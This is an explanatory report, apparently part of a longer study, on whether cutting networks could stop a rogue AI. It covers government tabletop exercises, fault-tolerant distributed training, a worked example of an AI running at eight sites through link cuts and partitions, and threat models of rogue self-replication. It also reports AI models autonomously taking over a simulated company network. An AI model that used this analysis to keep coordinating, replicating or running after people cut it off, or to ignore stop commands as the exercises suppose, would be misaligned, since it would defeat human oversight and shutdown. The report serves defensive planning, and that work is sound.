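In all four runs, participants questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the systems under attack, or even a targeted one. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first. They also thought officials would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the equipment. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into such equipment, since an AI that had taken over the software could ignore a command to stop.

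These doubts were about robots, vehicles and utilities rather than the whole internet, but the obstacle was much the same as in Vermeer's study. Private companies control the equipment, and the government had no ready way to direct them all at once.

Uncertainty about who was responsible could delay a shutdown further. If China had launched the attack, participants saw it as an act of war that called for military preparations. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, but a few steps made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

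The exercises are evidence of what experienced people expect, but nobody tried to shut anything down, so they don't show what the government can do. The scenario also made a pessimistic answer likely, because it had the AI spreading worldwide by the second half. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises, so they aren't independent support for his conclusions.

Participants in every run wanted a back channel to Beijing for such a crisis, and those in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Even if it hadn't, shutting down the internet would disrupt telephone service, since many calls now travel over internet links. A government would need separate, tested lines to other governments and to the network operators before ordering a shutdown.

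## Google DeepMind's test of training across sites that fail

Cutting the links between data centres would stall a conventional training run that uses all of them, because each site must exchange results with the others before it can continue. In April 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that lets the remaining sites continue. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent hardware failures. The method kept 88% of the computing time productive, compared with 58% for the better of two conventional arrangements. The researchers tested it against failing chips, not deliberately cut links.

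### Why one failure stops a whole training run

Training a model takes many small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The simplest way to divide this work between sites is data parallelism. Every site has a copy of the model, processes its share of the batch and sends its gradient to the others. All the sites then apply the average gradient, so their copies stay identical.

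No site can start the next step until it has the results from every other site. A slow chip therefore delays all the others, and a broken one prevents the step from finishing. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*, when a machine disappears during an exchange, ordinary training software leaves the exchange hanging until it times out. The whole job then ends, and the run has to restart from its last checkpoint (a saved copy). When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Spare machines and frequent checkpoints make such interruptions manageable in a single data centre.

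Companies still want to train across several data centres because one site may not have enough electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single buildings. One solution is to connect the sites closely enough that they work as one. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial system that links two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of private fibre. If all 12 strands follow the same route, a digger could cut them all at once and disconnect the two sites.

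Tight coupling on a much larger scale would need links with enormous capacity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. To train a model with 72 trillion parameters, or weights, neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The network would be affordable, at about $410 million, or less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, but its traffic would be very hard to reroute if a link were cut. Microsoft could reroute its traffic after the Red Sea cuts because other cables had room for it, whereas hardly any other route could carry 6 petabits per second.

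### Training alone and merging later

DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023 to reduce the traffic between sites. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model. All the learners start a round with the same weights, take a fixed number of steps on their own data without contacting one another, and then merge their changes.

Suppose there are M learners. If θ is the set of shared weights at the start of the round, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the weights each learner ends up with, the merge first averages the changes:

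Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)].

It then uses that average to update the shared weights:

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

OuterOpt, the outer optimiser, is a rule for how far to move the weights. The simplest rule subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the learners' weights. If one weight starts at 1.00 and three learners finish with 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86, the changes are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14. Their average is 0.10, so the new weight is 0.90. DiLoCo's rule adds momentum, so each merge also moves the weights partly in the direction of earlier merges. The researchers found this produced much better models than plain averaging.

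With 100 steps between merges, the learners exchange data a hundredth as often as in conventional training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors used up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. But each merge still sent the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and merges them at different times while training continues, though a failed learner could still hold up the others.

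### Sites that don't wait for one another

Decoupled DiLoCo adds a central program called the syncer, and it no longer requires every learner to take part in every merge. In the experiments, the researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and merged one fragment per step, so each fragment's turn came every 24 steps. A merge works like this:

1. After each step, every learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken, and how much data it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
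2. The syncer waits for a minimum number of reports, called the quorum. In most experiments the quorum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower learners can be included.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes and sends the result to every learner it can reach.
5. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment. It has kept training throughout.

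Learners that have done more work since the last merge have more influence on the result. The researchers weight each learner by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of data, such as parts of words) it has processed since then by its number of tokens per step. Counting tokens in millions, a healthy learner that processed 24 million in 24 steps has a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. A learner that has lost half its chips might process 12 million in the same 24 steps, which gives it a weight of 12 × 0.5 = 6, a quarter of the healthy learner's.

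The grace window made a large difference in one experiment, where eight learners ran on two generations of chips with different speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, goodput (the share of allocated computing time that does useful training work) was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on tests with images fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because most merges included work from only one learner. Adding the grace window kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back to 37.0.

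A learner that drops out briefly can resume with slightly old weights, which the next updates replace one fragment at a time. After a longer absence, it must copy a full set of weights and its optimiser's records from a healthy learner. The syncer's updates keep arriving during the transfer, so the returning learner stores them and applies them at the end. The researchers limit this recovery to 24 of the syncer's steps so that no learner rejoins with weights too far out of date.

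Google DeepMind also tested learners that joined only part of the time, as chips that are idle at night could. A run with four permanent learners and up to 12 temporary ones finished in 62% of the time the four would have needed alone, with no clear loss of quality.

### Consistency, availability and partition tolerance

Douillard and colleagues explain their design by analogy with the CAP theorem, a result about databases that run on several machines. When a partition cuts some of the machines off from the others, the database can't guarantee both consistency, where everyone sees the same data, and availability, where every request gets an answer. For example, two branches of a bank might lose contact just before the two holders of a joint account containing £100 each ask a different branch for all of it. The branches can either both pay, which overdraws the account, or make the customers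 wait until the connection returns.

In the training version, consistency means that every chip works with the same weights. Availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when connections are slow or unstable. Conventional training puts consistency first, so it stops when either problem occurs. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up strict consistency by letting the learners' weights differ for a while.

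Training can tolerate this better than a bank can, because the learners' weights are slightly different versions of one model, and their average is usually a good model too. Nobody has shown that this holds no matter how long the learners are separated. The researchers also use a weaker definition of partition tolerance than the usual one, which covers a complete break in communication.

After a complete break, only the learners that could still reach the syncer would go on improving the shared model. The others could keep training, but their weights would drift apart, because learners don't normally exchange weights directly. When the connection returned, they would probably have to copy the shared model and discard what they had learned since the break.

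### Results with a chip failing every 26 seconds

The researchers used chaos engineering, which means deliberately causing failures to see how a system performs. They trained on roughly a thousand real chips, so they used a simulator to generate the failures of a far larger cluster. When a simulated chip failed, the real run processed a smaller batch, as the larger cluster would have done.

Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, or once every 31.5 million seconds or so, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips had a failure roughly every 26 seconds. Meta's chips were much more reliable, with an average of 16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,100 days, or nearly six years, between interruptions for each chip. At Meta's rate, a cluster would need about 7 million chips to fail as often as the simulated one did.

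| Arrangement | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Two learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

An elastic run can remove a faulty group of chips and continue with the rest, but it first has to stop for tens of seconds to reorganise. With 1.2 million chips and a failure every 26 seconds, it spends much of its time reorganising. When the same chips are divided among eight learners, each has 150,000 chips and a failure only every three and a half minutes, and the other seven keep running when one fails. The eight learners therefore have the same goodput as one elastic learner with 150,000 chips. At least one of the eight was running essentially all the time, while a single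 elastic learner with all 1.2 million chips ran 59% of the time.

DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27% for training without elasticity. The 58% for elastic training is a fairer comparison, since Google already had an elastic method for its Gemini 2.5 models.

### Were the resulting models worse?

The announcement gives an average benchmark score of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for conventional training. The fuller results below are for models with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens.

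| Training method | Simulated failures | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, elastic | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Conventional, elastic | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled, eight learners | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled, eight learners | 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The two methods differ by less than a point, and so do the two conventional runs. But Epoch AI, using an earlier study of DiLoCo, estimates that going from one learner to eight does as much harm as dividing the computing power by 1.5. A loss of that size could easily fail to show up on benchmarks like these. When the DeepMind researchers gave a conventional 2-billion-parameter model five times as much data, its text average rose from 61.8 to 64.5. At that rate, 1.5 times as much data would add about 0.7 of a point, which is hard to tell from chance.

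Results from longer training give some evidence that the loss is now smaller. After 26 billion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly worse on text when trained with eight decoupled learners than with conventional training (54.4 against 55.1). After 1.3 trillion tokens, it scored slightly better (64.9 against 64.5). Dividing the cluster further, into sixteen learners, gave slightly worse results than eight in short runs. The largest models in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model.

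### Bandwidth between eight data centres

The best-known result comes from a simulation of eight data centres training a 5-billion-parameter model, with each training step assumed to take one second. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, conventional training needed links of 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second.

By a rough calculation, most of the saving comes from sending one fragment at a time and compressing the numbers. Five billion parameters at 16 bits each make 80 gigabits. Sending one of 24 fragments per step reduces this to 3.3 gigabits, and compressing each number to 4 bits reduces it to 0.83. The calculation leaves out how the data travel between sites, but the simulated figures are almost the same, at 3.3 gigabits per second without compression and 0.84 with it. In a test on a smaller model, compression to 4 bits did almost no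 harm, but compression to 2 bits ruined the model.

With such low requirements, a site that normally had 100 gigabits per second could lose 99% of its bandwidth and still take part in routine merging. Rejoining after a long absence takes more bandwidth, because the returning learner has to receive about three times the model's size, or 240 gigabits in this example, within 24 steps. With one-second steps, that requires 10 gigabits per second. On a slower link, the other learners would eventually have to wait for the transfer, so a poor backup connection might be good enough to keep a site in the run but not to bring it back.

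DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Three of the eight learners were in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The run was about as fast as one with all eight in the same data centre. Conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower according to Douillard, while the research paper gives "more than 10-20 times". The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning conventional training would have arranged much larger links.

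The paper doesn't report any deliberate failures in the 12-billion-parameter run. So DeepMind has tested training over real distances and training with simulated failures, but it hasn't published a test of both together.

### Cuts and attacks that DeepMind didn't test

No published experiment separated the sites for hours or days. The simulator could remove chips, slow down learners and give them different speeds, but the researchers report no results for a network split into two groups.

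Google DeepMind also did not test losing the syncer for a long time. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which they consider very stable, and has one part for each learner. The design relies on a learner's part continuing to run when the learner fails. That is reasonable when a chip breaks, but whether it holds after a cable cut depends on where the part is. In the bandwidth simulation, the data centres pass data round a ring, which suggests that each site hosts its own part. If so, cutting off a site would also cut off its part of the syncer.

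If the whole syncer became unreachable, the learners could keep training for a while, but nothing would synchronize their weights. For extreme failures, the researchers fall back on restarting from a checkpoint, which would lose the progress made since it was saved.

Hostile interference could also be worse than random failure. An attacker who knew the network could concentrate on the syncer, or repeatedly break a site's link while it was trying to rejoin. An intruder who controlled a learner could send false weights to the syncer, although that would require breaking in. The 88% applies to a system in which chips fail independently and mostly come back, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would withstand a planned attack.

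### Training over ordinary internet connections

Some groups already train models on computers that volunteers and small companies connect over the public internet. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) with ordinary data parallelism would take about eight days for each exchange of data and 5,000 years in total.

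DiLoCo makes much smaller runs practical. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 machines. The machines worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 7, so they spent 84% of the time computing. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the average synchronising time as 8.3 minutes, which would reduce that share to 82%.

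Lidin's group trained a model seven times as large with much shorter interruptions. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight high-end chips, contributed to each round. They worked for 20 minutes and synchronised for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Participants could come and go, and a few spares were usually ready to replace anyone who left. The run also included checks for bad or copied submissions to protect against dishonest participants, which DeepMind's experiments didn't need.

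Covenant-72B also had a shared dependency. Each participant uploaded its updates to Cloudflare's storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. A long failure of that service would have stopped the merging even if every participant's computer and internet connection had been working.

In July 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported on a run with a different design, in which 330 contributing machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. During the run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each machine held only one of seven consecutive parts of the model, so training would have stopped if every machine with a particular part had left. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre. In smaller tests, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an averaging round, but it recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

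Adding more sites also makes each one less useful. Going from one site to eight multiplied the computing needed for an equally good model by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single site. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and no one has tested DiLoCo with anything like 10,000 sites.

Training over the internet remains far behind the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B didn't close the gap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens required 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a model from 2025. In *ImportAI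 449*, Clark (2026) compares Covenant-72B to the models people were using in 2023 or 2024.

Covenant-72B was the largest training run over the internet as of March 2026. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a model about 14 times as large on the same network. Internet training has been growing about 20-fold a year, while frontier training has been growing fivefold. Epoch calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts they will continue, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to assemble enough chips this decade.

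A rogue AI with only such scattered machines could probably train a new model, but one much weaker than the best that companies were training at the time. It would need far less bandwidth to run copies of a model it already had than to train one.

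## A worked example: an AI at eight sites loses its links

A finished model can run at each site without exchanging results with the others, so losing the network disrupts it less than it disrupts a training run. How much less depends on what the sites were using the network for. Suppose an AI runs at eight sites. Each has its own power supply, a full copy of a trillion-parameter model, and enough chips to run 1,250 instances of it as agents, or 10,000 across all eight sites. Each site also has a 1 gigabit per second connection, modest for a data centre, which it uses to reach both the other sites and the outside world.

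### Copying the model and sending messages

At eight bits per parameter, the model is 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte, and takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second. The agents' messages need much less capacity. A token of text is about four bytes, or 32 bits, so if every agent sends 100 tokens a second, the total is 10,000 × 100 × 32 = 32 million bits, or 32 megabits, per second. Each site sends an eighth of that, 4 megabits per second, which is 0.4% of its capacity.

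| Connection | Time to send the example model (1 terabyte) | Time to send Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | Agents that could each send 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 312,500 |
| 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed | 37 hours | 58 hours | 18,750 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 days | 3,125 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days | 312 |

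A trillion parameters is a realistic size for an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) describes one from April 2026. The same Chinese company released a larger model, Kimi K3, in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) reports that its files total 1.56 terabytes. Those files are only about 1.5 times the size of the example's because K3 uses roughly four bits per parameter.

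K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is probably about the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the same number of parameters. The weights became public in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

The rate of 100 tokens a second is a guess, but agents couldn't use a much higher one. If each agent read everyone else's messages, it would receive about a million tokens a second. K3's context window holds about a million tokens, so it would fill up in one second. A group this large would need coordinators to pass on summaries, and the agents' capacity to read messages would probably limit the group before the network did.

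### Without domain names

If DNS fails everywhere, all eight sites keep computing. They can keep exchanging messages if they have stored one another's addresses, as Vermeer supposed a rogue AI might. They lose contact with outside services, such as search engines, payment systems and cloud companies, as their cached DNS records expire. An agent writing a program from local files may carry on for hours, but one that needs a new web page has to wait.

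The effects can vary between services at the same company. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had a DNS failure at one of its sites in October 2024 that disrupted services for nearly 19 hours. According to a summary of Oleksy's report in *GitHub Availability Report*, only 4% of users of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, got worse service, but code search failed completely for about four hours.

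### With 1% of the capacity

A 99% cut leaves each site with 10 megabits per second. Each site sends only 4 megabits per second of agent messages, so they still fit if they take priority over other traffic. But if every message had to go to all seven other sites, each site would need to send 7 × 4 = 28 megabits per second, nearly three times what it has left, and the agents would have to send fewer or shorter messages.

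Large transfers slow down far more. Sending a new version of the model between sites would take 9.3 days instead of 2.2 hours, although engineers can sometimes send a small set of changes instead of the whole model. The starting capacity matters as much as the percentage lost. If each site had begun with 100 gigabits per second, it would still have 1 gigabit per second after the cut and could send the whole model in a few hours.

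Delay can also have the same effect as loss, because programs stop waiting for a reply after a set time. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay to communication between AI agents. The message arrived late in 58.3% of runs, and the receiving program timed out in the other 41.7%. Software designed for a fast network might therefore fail on a slow one that could still carry all its messages.

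### One site cut off

Cutting off one site isolates 12.5% of the computing power without switching it off. The 1,250 agents there continue their local work, as do the other seven sites. The loss is larger for work shared between sites. Eight sites form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and the isolated site belongs to seven of them, so a quarter of the tasks that need two sites stop or have to start again elsewhere.

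The table extends this calculation to tasks that need three sites and to larger breaks. It assumes that tasks use sites at random.

| Sites that a task needs | Interrupted when one site is cut off | Interrupted by a split into five and three | Interrupted when all eight are cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 7/28 = 25% | 15/28 ≈ 54% | 100% |
| Three | 21/56 = 37.5% | 45/56 ≈ 80% | 100% |

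A system that kept each task at a single site would avoid nearly all these interruptions, but it could not combine data or skills held in different places, which may have been the reason for connecting the sites.

Agents may still finish an interrupted task if they can get the missing information another way. Zhou's group had small teams of agents carry out 100 tasks, such as fixing software and using shopping websites, and interfered with one kind of message in each run. Of the 15,882 runs in which the interference took effect, 80.2% failed, though some would have failed anyway. In the most resilient arrangement, the agent doing the work also sent its results directly to the agent making the final decision. These teams succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with about 3% for two arrangements with only one path.

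The second path helped almost only by delivering results that already existed. If the original request got lost, nobody did the work, so there was nothing to send by either path. Some teams recovered by fetching the information again. In one set of 110 runs with a lost message, 82 teams later received another table of data, and 74 of them succeeded. The 28 teams that received no later table all failed.

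For the eight-site AI, this suggests that losing a site causes only a delay if the other sites can repeat its work or already have its results. If the lost site holds the only copy of some data, tasks that need the data must wait until the site returns. Zhou's group used three fairly small models, and a stronger one might be better at finding substitutes. But switching between those three models rescued at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while adding the second path rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

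The agents may not notice when part of a message is missing. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message but left it readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning. A message that never arrived was much easier to detect. Losing a connection completely may therefore do less hidden damage than having an unreliable one that delivers incomplete messages. However, ordinary internet protocols detect and resend most lost data before an agent sees it.

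### Five sites on one side and three on the other

If the sites split into groups of five and three, the larger group has 62.5% of the computing power and the smaller has 37.5%. Each group can still run the model and coordinate its own agents, but the groups can't exchange messages, so each group's information about the other goes out of date. If both are allowed to change shared plans and records, they may answer the same customer twice or rewrite the same program in incompatible ways.

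The designers could require a quorum, here a majority of the eight sites, for every change to the shared records. The group of five could then keep making changes, while the group of three could only read its old copies and work on private drafts. This prevents most conflicts but limits what three working sites can do. If the sites split four and four, neither side would have a majority, so all changes to the shared records would stop even though every site was running.

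Even a quorum doesn't prevent all conflicts. On 21 October 2018, maintenance work disconnected GitHub's main data centre, on the American East Coast, from its network hub for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the parts of its database management software that could still communicate formed a quorum and put the West Coast databases in charge. But the East Coast databases had already accepted a few seconds of changes that the West Coast had never received.

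By the time engineers began working out how to switch back, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes. Neither side had a complete record, and overwriting either one would have lost users' data. GitHub chose to protect the data by restoring huge databases from backups, which made recovery slower. Service was poor for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the partition. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 unmatched changes to reconcile.

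A group of capable agents might merge such records faster than GitHub's engineers did. Actions in the outside world would be harder to reconcile, because merging two databases doesn't unsend an email or cancel a payment.

AI agents interfere with one another's work even when the network is working. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave programming tasks to teams of up to five agents. When the agents chose their own tasks, they overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned in advance. The self-organised teams were also typically slower than a single agent.

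Assigning work in advance would help the two groups during a split, because each would know which jobs belonged to it. But it would also leave the jobs of unreachable agents undone. Mieczkowski and colleagues found a mild version of this problem, in which teams with fixed assignments spent longer waiting for their slowest member. Nobody has published a comparable test with thousands of agents at several sites, so the size of these effects in the example is uncertain.

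### All eight sites on their own

Complete isolation turns the system into eight separate AIs, each with an eighth of the computing power. Every site still has the model and electricity, so in principle no computation stops, but the sites can no longer coordinate. If one site improves its model, the other seven keep the old version, and if one finds a mistake in the shared plan, the others keep following that plan.

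Contact with the outside world stops too. The AI can't serve customers, receive payments, rent more machines, use online tools or ask anyone for help. Its agents can still analyse stored data, write software or work on mathematics, but they may run out of useful things to do. If a site has 10,000 stored jobs that each take an agent two hours, its 1,250 agents will finish them in 10,000 × 2 / 1,250 = 16 hours. The example assumes that the power stays on, but someone has to pay for it, and the people who control the building could turn it off.

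Isolation has to be nearly total to stop coordination. A connection of 1 megabit per second at each site could carry 25 tokens a second from every agent there, a quarter of the normal rate. That would be enough to share plans, warnings and short results, but too slow to distribute new models, since each transfer would take 93 days.

### A model divided between the sites

The AI in this example is resilient mostly because each site has a complete copy. Another design divides one model's layers between sites, so that each site runs its own layers on a token and passes the intermediate result to the next. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this lets servers with only a few gigabytes of chip memory together run a model that none of them could hold alone.

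If each of the eight sites holds one part of the model and has no substitute, cutting off any site stops all 10,000 agents. Suppose each site is reachable 99% of the time and failures are independent. All eight are then reachable at once only 0.99⁸ ≈ 92% of the time, so the divided model is unavailable for nearly two hours a day on average. If each site instead holds a complete copy, the system loses an average of 1% of its capacity and almost never becomes entirely unreachable. Real failures often affect several sites at once, which makes the difference between the two designs smaller.

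The divided model also needs far more bandwidth. K3 passes 7,168 numbers per token from one layer to the next. At 16 bits each, they take up about 14 kilobytes, roughly 3,600 times as much as the token's four bytes of text. Producing a million tokens a second for the 10,000 agents would require about 115 gigabits per second between each site and the next. The example's 1-gigabit connections could support only 87 agents at 100 tokens a second, and after a 99% cut they couldn't support even one.

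Published measurements agree well with the estimate of 14 kilobytes. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) divided a 30-billion-parameter model between machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*). Each step sent 416 kilobytes for 32 requests, or 13 kilobytes per token. Transfers between the sites took 56.6% of the running time, compared with 17.8% for transfers inside a data centre.

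Their own system, BloomBee, compresses the data and keeps computing while it sends it. On connections limited to 20 megabits per second, it produced 67 tokens a second across the 32 requests, or about two for each. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of system for work such as processing large batches of documents, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

A model can also be divided within its layers, so that several machines work on each layer together. Xu (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, found that this method answers short requests faster but sends much more data. Chen's group considers it unsuitable for the internet because the machines have to exchange results repeatedly within every layer.

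### Copies outside human control

In November 2024 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a threat model called rogue replication, an early account of how copies of an AI on many machines might matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites METR's work, warns about AI that can copy itself, spread between computers and adapt to obstacles without human help. It argues that shutting down servers would no longer work against an AI that could do this reliably.

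The eight-site example partly supports this argument. Shutting down one site would remove an eighth of the computing power but leave seven complete copies, so people would have to reach all eight to stop the system. But losing the network would still remove much of the danger of replication, because isolated copies couldn't spread to new machines, share improvements or earn money to pay for more computing.

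Replicating a powerful model also takes more than a good connection. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier system would have to obtain or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. An AI based on a model like K3, whose weights are already public, would avoid the first barrier but still face the second. Moonshot AI's description of K3 on Dell's site lists only one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

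Chip owners could probably deny a known rogue AI access to most of the world's chips. Some AI safety researchers therefore worry less about replication than about misaligned models that companies deploy on purpose. Those models start with legitimate access to computers and sensitive work.

*Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that copy the small files describing their personality and goals, but not the model's weights. If those files totalled 100 kilobytes, sending them at 1 megabit per second would take less than a second, compared with 93 days for the example model. Such agents could spread over very poor connections, but unless the new machine already had a suitable model, each copy would stop working when it lost contact with the company running its model.

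## Is disruption easier than taking control?

Disrupting a network usually costs less to attempt than breaking into one, and it takes less skill. But most disruptions end within hours, while an intruder can keep control of a system for months. AI has also made break-ins much cheaper, at least in tests, so the difference in cost is shrinking.

The table compares the main incidents with a typical break-in. Time to effect starts at the final command, false announcement or flood, so it excludes preparation. Most of the break-in details come from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by the security company Mandiant in 2025. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated defence, quotes the 29-minute figure.

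| Case | Access needed | Skill and cost | Time to effect | Duration | Who could repair it | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 (accident) | Staff access to the backbone | One faulty command | Minutes | 6–7 hours | Facebook's engineers, on site | Slower pages on sites with Facebook buttons |
| AWS, October 2025 (accident) | Control of AWS's DNS software | A rare timing error | Immediate | Nearly 3 hours for the database, over 14 for other services | AWS | Customers such as Perplexity |
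| Cloudflare, November 2025 (accident) | Permission to change a database | A routine change | 23 minutes | 5 h 38 min | Cloudflare | Visitors to many unrelated websites |
| Telegram, 2026 (hijack) | A network that can announce routes | Ordinary routing skills | Probably minutes | At least 13 hours, with a break | Rcom, its carriers and, briefly, Telegram | Telegram users outside India |
| Softaculous, 2026 (hijack, then break-ins) | Another company's network | High skill | Unknown | 33 hours for the hijack, with a break, and longer for the break-ins | Hetzner for the routes, each owner for the servers | Hosting companies and their customers |
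| Dyn, 2016 (flood) | About 100,000 infected devices | Skill to build a botnet, or money to rent one | Probably minutes | 3 h 20 min, in two waves | Dyn | Twitter, Netflix and other customers |
| Record flood, November 2025 | A botnet of 1–4 million devices | Hundreds to thousands of dollars to rent a part | Seconds | 35 seconds | Automatic filters | Owners of the infected devices |
| Red Sea cables, 2025 (probably an accident) | A ship | Little skill | Immediate | About a day for Azure, at least 5 months for the cables | Repair crews with permits | Internet users in several countries |
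| Typical break-in, 2025 | A software flaw, a stolen login or a deceived employee | From very little to very high | 29 minutes, on average, to reach a second machine | 14 days (median) | The owner, sometimes by rebuilding everything | Customers whose data or logins the intruder takes |

Disruption is clearly easier than taking control in the sense that it takes fewer resources to attempt. It is less clear whether it takes fewer resources for each hour of effect, or whether it is more likely to produce a lasting result.

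### The price of an attempt

Some DDoS-for-hire sites charged as little as €10 to knock a target offline, according to Europol figures reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The customer needed the target's IP address and almost no technical skill. TechRadar's *DDoS-for-hire operation taken down in major police sting* adds that longer attacks cost more. Breached.company, a weaker source, gives prices from a few dollars for a short burst to thousands for a long, heavy flood.

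Many people have at least looked into buying an attack. During Operation PowerOFF, investigators obtained databases with more than 3 million accounts at services that sell them, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some of those accounts may be duplicates or belong to people who never ordered an attack.

Break-ins used to take much more skilled work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites 2017 research in which turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Intruders can often avoid that work by using a stolen login or tricking someone over the phone. They can also buy access. Kutscher describes criminals who specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to a ransomware group. The median time between the first entry and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

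AI has also cut the cost of the skilled work. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier test and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 runs without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of running each model.

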